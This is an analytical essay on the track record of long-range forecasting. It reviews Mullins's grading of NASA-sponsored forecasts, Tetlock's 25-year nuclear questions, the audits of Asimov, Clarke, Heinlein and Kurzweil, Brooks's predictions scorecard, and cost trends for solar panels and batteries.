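Mullins found that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. If this holds generally, it contradicts the suspicion that forecasters expect dramatic inventions too soon. On average across all methods, weighted by the number of events, events came about a year sooner than predicted.

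But this average covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, out of the 423 left after Mullins removed the extreme cases. The other 187 (44%) have no actual event date to compare with the forecast.

Leaving out inventions that never arrive can completely hide a forecaster's bias. Suppose that in 1970 someone predicts ten inventions for 1990. Five arrive, in 1984, 1987, 1990, 1993 and 1996. Their timing errors are −6, −3, 0, +3 and +6 years, which average zero. The other five never arrive, so they don't enter the average, and the forecaster appears unbiased.

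An auditor who grades the list in 2018 knows that each of the five missing inventions is at least 28 years late. Entering them as +28 raises the average error from zero to +14 years. This is a minimum, because the inventions may take much longer or never come. Statisticians call such data censored. The same problem occurs in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end, because leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

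Some of the events Mullins listed as unrealised have since happened. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected doctors to be able to correct hereditary defects by molecular engineering in 2000. In 2018 the analysts marked this as unrealised, noting that researchers were still studying gene editing for sickle cell disease. Regulators approved the first such treatment in late 2023, so an auditor today would probably score the forecast as 23 years too early.

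Not all 187 forecasts were too optimistic, however. In 1975 NASA predicted that by 2000 a space mission would need to transmit at least 30% less data than in 1974 to meet its objectives. The forecast went unrealised because NASA had greatly underestimated how much the use of data would grow. The whole Skylab programme of the 1970s was planned to produce about five gigabytes, while the Terra satellite, launched in 1999, sent back 194 gigabytes a day.

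Other unrealised forecasts are neither optimistic nor pessimistic. The OECD study predicted that Australia and New Zealand's share of world output would fall from 1.3% to 1%, but it never fell that far. Kahn and Wiener expected South America's population to keep growing by 2.7% a year, but growth slowed. It makes no sense to call either event late. Anyone using the 187 forecasts to measure bias would first have to sort them by what they claimed, which Mullins did not do.

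Mullins also did not separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of adoption, although the grading rules treat them differently. Under those rules, a prediction that flying cars will exist by 2010 counts as correct, but a prediction that they will be commonplace by then does not. Sorting the technology forecasts this way would test the first two suspected patterns much more directly than the overall success rate does.

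### Why the RAND experts look both too optimistic and too cautious

Expert opinion has the lowest success rate of any large group in the study, yet the predicted events that did occur happened about six years earlier than forecast, on average. After Mullins removed three extreme cases, 58 expert forecasts remained. Ten succeeded, nine came true outside the permitted period, and 39 had not come true when the analysts checked. Those 39 account for most of the failures but are not included in the average timing error.

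Many of the 39 misses were dramatic. The panel expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. By 2000, it expected a landing on Mars, mining on the Moon, fusion power and passenger travel by ballistic rocket. These misses support the idea that forecasters expect too many dramatic new capabilities, at least for a panel questioned at the height of the space race. The 39 also include less dramatic forecasts, such as teaching machines in general use by 1984.

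The events that came early are weaker evidence of caution than they appear. Two of the 19 happened in 1961, three years before Gordon and Helmer published their report: France approved lithium as a mood stabiliser, and the US Army introduced a very small nuclear weapon. Mullins recorded an error of −23 years for each, though the analysts suspected that they had misunderstood what the panel meant. Without these two events, the experts' average error is about −4.3 years instead of −6.3.

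The remaining gap may arise largely because Mullins's rule treats a description of 1984 as a prediction of when things would begin. Anything in an accurate description of 1984 must have started by then, and could have started long before. Even a panel that described the year perfectly would therefore get negative timing errors. So the average doesn't show that the experts expected these technologies to take longer than they did.

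### What would a random guess have scored?

Mullins compared the success rates with that of a random guess. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years, a period equal to the longest forecast in the sample (36 years) plus the largest timing error that Mullins kept (23 years). If the guess looks *t* years ahead, the permitted period is 1 + 0.6*t* years long, and the chance of success is

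(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59.

That gives 12% for a ten-year guess and 38% for a 36-year guess. Averaging over every length from 1 to 36 years gives 21%, which Mullins used as the baseline.

This average includes lengths of one to nine years, although the study accepted only forecasts of ten years or more. Starting at ten raises the baseline to 25%. But in the model, every event happens within 59 years. In reality, many never happen, so a random guess is less likely to succeed than the model implies.

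Mullins concluded that all seven methods beat guessing. This doesn't follow for expert opinion, which succeeded in 10 of 58 forecasts, or 17%, below the baseline. Mullins tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and took the lack of clear evidence that it did worse as evidence that it did better. By the same count, quantitative trends succeeded in 38 of 78 forecasts, well above either baseline.

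Muehlhauser finds the whole comparison unconvincing because a random date is a sensible alternative only to a forecast of when something will happen. The sample also includes forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, as well as forecasts that a situation would continue or that gave a growth rate for a whole period. Mullins nevertheless gave many of these forecasts a timing error of zero, which helps make the forecasters as a group look unbiased.

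### Muehlhauser's seven reasons

Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why it is hard to learn much from old forecasting exercises, including the ones Mullins graded.

1. Forecasters are often too vague. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be.
2. The facts can be hard to find even when the forecast is precise. To check a prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, the analysts had to estimate from figures for other years.
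3. Forecasters seldom state probabilities. Treating "likely" and "will" as the same prediction, as Mullins did, discards what little they did express about their confidence.
4. There is usually no baseline, as with Kahn and Wiener's list.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since they rarely had a plan to check the results and seldom competed with anyone on the same questions.
6. The studies were not experiments. When one method scores higher, the cause may be the subject, the forecasters or the wording.
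7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones a person now needs to make. Muehlhauser was thinking of a grantmaker's forecasts, which are often hurried and about things that have never happened before.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study but suggests that other researchers could regrade its forecasts. Some findings don't depend on the disputed rules. However one defines the permitted period, the Moon base and Mars landing that the panel forecast did not happen, and serious institutions produced many other forecasts that never came true. Forecasts of quantitative trends did better in this sample, but that advantage may be specific to NASA's subject. The balance between early and late events holds only for events that happened, and partly reflects how Mullins assigned the dates.

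### Forecasts with probabilities, 25 years later

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions and requiring numerical probabilities. His project, Expert Political Judgment, began in the 1980s and dealt mostly with events up to five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found that the typical gap between experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years and 16 for longer ones, which mostly covered three to five years. People often cite the project as evidence that experts' accuracy falls towards chance after five years, which suggests a larger decline than Muehlhauser found.

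The project also included a few 25-year questions, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

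Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the probability given and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
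| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.078 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

The last column is a demanding baseline because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation easily beat both it and the other forecasters. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues, replying to commentators in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, called it a surprise that the specialists succeeded as far as 25 years ahead. But specialists in borders and secession did no better than anyone else.

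Accuracy declined with time for forecasts of both nuclear proliferation and border changes, but about two and a half times faster for borders. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. Forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and too few border changes, though the error on borders was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts.

The evidence for long-range skill is still limited. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers in the period: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice, because both rounds asked about them. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of succeeding. *Prediction in international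 relations is hard sometimes*, one of the commentaries, welcomes the systematic grading of a whole set of predictions but also points out that the set covered only slow-moving topics.

The nuclear questions were about which countries would acquire a technology that had existed since 1945. This is closer to forecasting adoption than invention, so the specialists' success doesn't show that a similar group could predict which new machines will exist in 25 years.

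In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within the next 25 years. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out between 2007 and 2022. One 25-year period is too little evidence to tell whether 11% or 18% was closer to the real risk.

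## Track records of individual futurists

Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu each graded the track records of individual futurists in 2022 and came to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, judged the record to be fine. Luu, a programmer and blogger, found that the professional futurists with enough concrete predictions to score got only 3 to 10% of those predictions right.

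### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. People often replied by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) tried to answer this by looking at the records of people who were thoughtful but not famous for having been right. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three" and looked them up, which gave him Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

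Arb Research, a small consultancy, did the work in about eight weeks. It collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. Its staff searched the files for predictions involving technology, and contractors helped grade them as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Each prediction also got a difficulty score from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). Arb published all the grades and offered readers $5 for each one they persuaded it to change.

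The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left the ambiguous cases out of the hit rate, and the fifth column gives the rate with them counted as wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if ambiguous cases are wrong | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
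| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most because his predictions were detailed. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London, but in 1960 he imagined huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea. Heinlein correctly predicted, among other things, that nobody would travel in time.

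The correct predictions about reading on a phone and working from a distant island both concern everyday uses of technology, so they count against the suspicion that forecasters overlook such uses. But these examples are hand-picked, and Arb did not grade predictions about everyday uses separately.

The difficulty scores are the weakest part of the audit. Arb first gave Clarke's prediction about Tahiti a 4 and later lowered it to 3, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake. The graders also knew which predictions had come true. A prediction can look prescient just because it came true, which would raise the hit rate among the "difficult" ones.

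Writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either". Karnofsky concluded that one could call them mediocre but not clueless.

### Futurists from a Wikipedia list

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Six of them had made no predictions that Luu could find and grade, or were not really futurists. Most of the other eight had made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to give a meaningful accuracy rate. The three Luu could score were the inventor Ray Kurzweil (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) and the business author Patrick Dixon (10%).

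Luu thinks these futurists relied on a few big ideas, knew too little about the subjects they applied them to, and never seriously reviewed their own errors. Kurzweil's big idea was exponential growth. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually. According to Luu, the actual annual increase at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

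Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones and broadband instead. A forecaster can correctly predict that a technology will get cheaper and still misjudge how people will respond.

Kaku scored poorly even though he based his 1997 book *Visions* on interviews with more than 150 scientists, which suggests that consulting experts is not enough to make forecasts accurate. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, for example. Luu graded only about the first half of the book.

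Pessimists seemed no better, although Luu looked at them only informally. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and later changed this to "1970s and 1980s".

For contrast, Luu also graded some people with good records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu credits the best of them with deep knowledge of their fields. But Luu picked them from memory because they had done well, so these cases don't show how often deep knowledge leads to accurate forecasts. Wise's study of older predictions found no link between deep knowledge and accuracy.

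### Why the two audits disagree

Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up, especially by leaving near misses out of the count instead of counting them as misses. In the table above, counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers the three writers' hit rates by three to nine percentage points, which leaves even Heinlein at 28%, far above Dixon's 10%.

Vague wording raised Arb's figures too. Arb graded as "unambiguously right" a prediction that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not have graded this, because a statement that something may well happen cannot be proved wrong. Mullins's analysts rejected "may" and "could" for the same reason. Arb also counted as a success a series of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable.

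Luu accepts that Karnofsky's three writers would still do much better than Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon under stricter grading. The remaining gap probably comes from the choice of people. Karnofsky picked writers who were famous for their stories, and many of their predictions were modest, while Luu's list is of people who became known for announcing great changes. Nobody has graded both groups under one set of rules, so how much of the difference is due to the forecasters and how much to the graders is unknown.

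Luu and Karnofsky also wanted to know different things. Luu was looking for methods that a reader could trust, and by that standard a record of confident failures is strong evidence against a method. Karnofsky only needed to show that predictions about the distant future are not worthless. He argues that his claim about this century would deserve to be taken seriously even if forecasts about AI were no better than Heinlein's. He agrees that past futurists were overconfident, but treats this as a separate fault from being unable to say anything interesting and true. Someone could accept all of Luu's grades and still hold Karnofsky's view, and vice versa.

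### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil is the best case for studying how grading rules work, because several people have graded the same forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, which put 86% in the top two groups. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which he passed 102 of 108 predictions from the same book.

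Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was not satisfied with any existing scores of Kurzweil's predictions, so he recruited volunteers through online forums to score them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results for the predictions for 2009. A second round in 2020 covered the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot gives the percentages.

| Grader | Year predicted | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
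|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second volunteer group | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | mostly 2009 and 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

The number of predictions Kurzweil made for 2009 varies from 108 to 172 because graders divided the text differently. For example, he wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. With those marks, Kurzweil scores 50% if the passage counts as two predictions and zero if it counts as one.

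Graders can also disagree about predictions that combine several claims. Kurzweil expected computers with sharp displays to come in four sizes: a ring, a pin, a credit card and a thin book. He graded this essentially correct, pointing to e-readers, small music players and a computer worn on the wrist. Luu graded a Wikipedia paraphrase of the prediction false, because it joined the sizes with "and" and only the book-sized computers existed. If Luu had given equal credit for each size, it would have scored one quarter.

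Kurzweil also stretched the meaning of words. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. To show that this had happened, he cited jackets, vests and trousers with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Armstrong's instructions, set out in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, ruled out this kind of reading. Volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood a prediction to mean, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. They were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt or mark him down for saying something obvious.

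Predictions that come true late are harder to score. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM was building one that would start work in 2012, a signed timing error of +3 years. The prediction would fail under Luu's literal reading and under Armstrong's rules, which allowed a two-year delay. It would pass under Mullins's rule, which allowed a ten-year forecast to be off by three years. Kurzweil argues that his critics had said he would be wrong by decades or centuries, not that he would be a few years early. He has a $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's. If one passed only in 2033, he says, he would lose the money but his view of the future would have been the better one.

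That is a reasonable argument about who understood the trend, but it doesn't make the prediction correct. Anyone who had invested based on its date could have lost a lot of money.

The way grades are added up is also open to dispute. In the 2019 round, 12% of individual grades were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objects that these are shares of votes, not of predictions, and that only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as "true" when the votes for each are averaged. But averaging also lowers the "false" share, to 32 predictions, or 30%. Suppose eight graders call a prediction false (5 points) and two call it true (1 point). The average is 4.2, which rounds to "weakly false". Because averaging reduces both clear successes and clear failures, the 3% does not show that Armstrong's 12% was too generous.

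The volunteers' scores are the most credible of these because the volunteers had written rules and no reputation at stake. They scored Kurzweil's predictions at 30 to 42% for 2009 and about 24% for 2019. The longer forecasts seem to have been worse, although different people graded the two sets. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) called Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

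Whether a forecasting record is "surprisingly good" depends on how well we would expect someone else to do, and Muehlhauser lists the lack of such a baseline among the obstacles to all audits of this kind. Luu notes that Kurzweil's few successes tended to be dull, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested comparing Kurzweil with Joseph McMoneagle, a self-described psychic who published a book of technology predictions with dates attached in 1998.

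### Feasibility, dates and effects

Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* was that futurists judge what is feasible better than they judge dates or social effects. He added that they are bad at predicting which working prototypes will become popular products, and that educated opinion in general is far too pessimistic about what will become feasible.

Arb's data allow a partial test, because its graders separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its interaction with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from Karnofsky's totals gives these hit rates, without the ambiguous cases:

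| | What technology can do | Economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on capability. If the predictions were independent, a gap as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance about two times in a thousand. They are not independent, since Clarke made many related predictions about rockets, but the result agrees with Wise's finding on social effects.

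The same figures give less support to the idea that futurists judge feasibility well, since half of the capability predictions failed. Some of these failed only because the predicted date was too early. For example, Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983, but the first rover didn't drive there until 1997. Arb's data can't show how common this was, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb filled in the author's average.

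Kurzweil's predictions do have dates, and some of the failed ones were also too early. He expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009. He counts this as correct because a speech translation app for the iPhone appeared that October. Luu thought such software still worked poorly in 2022. In 2024, Samsung began selling phones that translate calls as people speak, so the signed timing error is between zero and +15 years, depending on how well the telephone has to translate.

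Other failures look like more than bad timing. The 34 volunteers who graded the 2019 predictions were unanimous on only five, all about virtual reality, which they rated false. One was that a fully convincing simulated sense of touch covering the whole body would be widely available. These predictions overestimated both capability and adoption, so they fit the first suspected pattern and contradict the second.

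### Brooks's bets on delay

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has taken the opposite side from Kurzweil. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about developments in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of these developments would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He predicted that others would happen "by" a given year, and that still others would not happen in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050.

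In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had found them very pessimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event doesn't happen before the stated date, even if it takes another thirty years. About four fifths of the dates in Brooks's tables are of this kind or say "not in my lifetime". In the summer of 2026, Brooks settled seven predictions ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and all six were right. The seventh set a 2026 deadline for suborbital tourist flights more than once a week, and it was wrong.

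Brooks's record is good evidence that the adoption of these machines was slower than companies promised in 2018, but weaker evidence that he can predict when anything will arrive. Caplan's perfect betting record has the same limitation, since he mostly bets against other people's extreme claims.

Brooks also has his own version of "essentially correct", a category called "hemming and hawing" that he introduced seven years after making his predictions. He uses it for cases such as his prediction that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between places of their choice in a major American city before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, already does this, but Brooks argues that its cars are not driverless in the sense people meant in 2018, because remote staff can instruct them when they get stuck. He does count them as driverless when he checks whether 50 cities have such services,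 but there the looser definition doesn't change the result.

His grades for AI are just as debatable. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as fulfilling this. But they are a form of deep learning, so a literal grader would mark the prediction wrong. On the other hand, he judges his forecast of conversational agents with long-term context by 2025 too optimistic because language models don't continuously update what they know. OpenAI's ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations that year, so a lenient grader would accept the forecast.

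Brooks was most surprised by how quickly the number of flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Brooks calculates that this took growth of 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. He had made no prediction about it, so it doesn't affect his score.

In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade to 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He doesn't say how to measure that.

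### Letting a language model do the grading

Audits like Arb's are slow and expensive, and few people's records get one. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer (2025) tested whether a language model could do part of the work. Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, gave OpenAI's models an Asimov article from the Toronto Star and asked them to extract the predictions and grade them by Arb's rules.

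Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. The model matched 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same grade as Arb did. It probably missed two because it did not classify them as technology predictions, and another two because it merged them with similar predictions about space. Merging also made the count of Kurzweil's predictions range from 108 to 172.

The results also varied from run to run. GPT-4o extracted from 6 to 17 predictions from the same text, and the later model o1 extracted from 12 to 17. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably be more consistent, but they could still apply a bad grading rule.

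Spicer's agreement figure needs some caution. The model's grades were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring them closer. The closer match after that shows only that the model follows Arb's standards, including the habit of passing vague statements, and not that it grades more accurately. Arb's grades had also been public since 2022, so they may have been in the model's training data. A fairer test would compare the model with several people working independently on articles that nobody had graded.

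Automated grading saves less time than it seems, because Arb spent five of its eight weeks collecting texts, which Spicer did not try to automate. Content filters can also skew which texts get graded. Spicer first tried a New York Times article by Asimov, but OpenAI's filter often blocked it.

A model's main advantage is that it can grade the same predictions many times under different rules. It could apply Luu's literal reading to Asimov and Arb's lenient one to Kurzweil, to measure how much of the gap between the two audits comes from the graders. It would still grade with hindsight. Because its training data shows which inventions succeeded, it may rate a failed prediction as sillier, or a successful one as more obvious, than a reader would have at the time.

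## Price and adoption records as a test of forecasts

Price forecasts are easier to grade than forecasts of inventions, because an auditor can compare the predicted price with the actual price, adjusted for inflation, without judging whether the forecast was prescient. Long price records also provide the baseline that Kahn and Wiener's list lacks, because anyone can calculate what a simple trend would have predicted in a given year.

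### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for any price that falls by a fixed percentage each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ e^(*μt*),

where *p*₀ is the starting price, *t* is the number of years and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put *μ* at about −0.10 for solar panels, so panels lost nearly 10% of their price each year and half of it in about seven years. For transistors *μ* was −0.50, a fall of 39% a year.

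In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time. In Wright's law,

*C* = *a x*^(−*b*),

where *x* is the number of units ever made, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same share, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−*b*).

*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* gives batteries a learning rate of 28%, so *b* is about 0.47. At that rate, a battery pack that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage now will cost $72 once manufacturers have made twice as many packs in total, and $52, $37 and $27 after further doublings. The fourth doubling saves only $10, compared with $28 for the first, and takes eight times as much additional production.

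Battery production has grown by 60% a year. At that rate, the total ever made doubles about every year and a half, and Wright's law predicts that the price will fall by 20% a year. That is also a fixed percentage each year, so nobody can tell the two laws apart while production grows exponentially.

Learning curves and Moore's law give different forecasts when growth slows. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* projects a price of $27 in 2050, down from around $100 in 2024. At 60% annual growth, the four doublings of cumulative production needed to reach that price would take only six years, so the projection must assume that growth slows a great deal. Under Moore's law, the price would keep falling at the old rate even if growth slowed.

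### Testing the laws on past prices

Researchers backtest a law by fitting it to the data available in some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested six proposed laws and dropped one that fitted past data well but forecast badly. Of the remaining five, Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind.

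Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. They also grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

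The backtest gives Wright's law an advantage because the researchers used actual production figures for the years being forecast. Wright's law predicts cost from the level of production, so a real forecaster would have to predict production first, which means predicting adoption.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose prices had clearly fallen. Using only six years of prices at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They measured each error against the technology's usual yearly fluctuations, and found that the average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

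*τ* + *τ*²/*m*,

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly price changes used to fit the trend, here five. The first term comes from random shocks that add up over time. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which matters more the further one extends it. The sum is 10 for a forecast of five years and 100 for one of 20 years, so the typical error, which is the square root, becomes about three times as large.

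This backtest bears on the third suspected pattern, that forecasters underestimate how far prices will fall. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, prices fell slightly more slowly than the trends predicted, the opposite of the suspected pattern, although few price records were long enough to test this.

However, Farmer and Lafond used the whole price record to decide which technologies were improving. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which rose in cost by about 14% a year in their data. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known to leave it out, so their result is about technologies that turned out to get cheaper.

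They also published a forecast of future solar panel prices. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and extending the 10% trend gives about 25 cents in 2025, with a 95% range, by their formula, of about 5 cents to about $1.25. Panels sold for around 10 cents that year, well below the central forecast but inside the range. Some of that fall may not last, because manufacturers were selling at a loss. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), from a research programme of the International Energy Agency, reports that panel prices in China had fallen more than 60% from their 2023 levels and that manufacturers' cumulative losses were approaching $5 billion.

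Agreement between Moore's law and Wright's law adds little reason to trust a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

### Experts and official forecasts of energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested whether experts do better than these trends. It compared forecasts from expert surveys and from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws with the actual costs of six technologies in 2019. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, lists the six as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water).

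The models' ranges, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true cost, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods produced medians that were too high for five of the six, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research centre involved in the study.

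This supports the third pattern, but less strongly than it might seem from five out of six, because all the forecasts looked ahead ten years at most and the technologies are related. Meng and colleagues think that new policies and market changes across the whole energy sector probably pushed costs down. If so, the five errors have a common cause, and another decade could produce errors in the other direction.

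Surveys and models of other energy technologies erred in the same direction. A collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but they reached that price in 2024. Wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be half what experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021).

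The error was largest for solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, while the average projection implied a fall of 23%.

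The 2,905 projections came from only nine modelling teams, so they are not 2,905 independent estimates. The teams called them projections to signal that they weren't forecasts. But they all missed in the same direction, and Way and colleagues identify a reason. In a model that uses Wright's law, cheap solar power leads to more construction, which makes it cheaper still. To contain this feedback, modellers limited how fast solar power could grow and set floors on its cost, but real costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors.

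Forecasts of how much solar power people would install have a more mixed record. The table gives the signed timing error for six official forecasts or scenarios. Three are from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, and three from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments.

| Source | What it expected | When it happened | Signed timing error (years) |
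|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, 1979 | 1.5% of US electricity in 2020 | about 2017 | −3 |
| EIA, 1990 | nearly 0.7% of US electricity in 2010 | 2014 | +4 |
| EIA, 2015 | 1.1% of US electricity in 2040 | 2016 | −24 |
| IEA outlook, 2010 | 294 gigawatts worldwide in 2030 | by 2016 | −14 |
| IEA roadmap, 2010 | 3,000 gigawatts worldwide in 2050 | early 2026 | −24 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | 657 gigawatts added in 2040 | 2025 | −15 |

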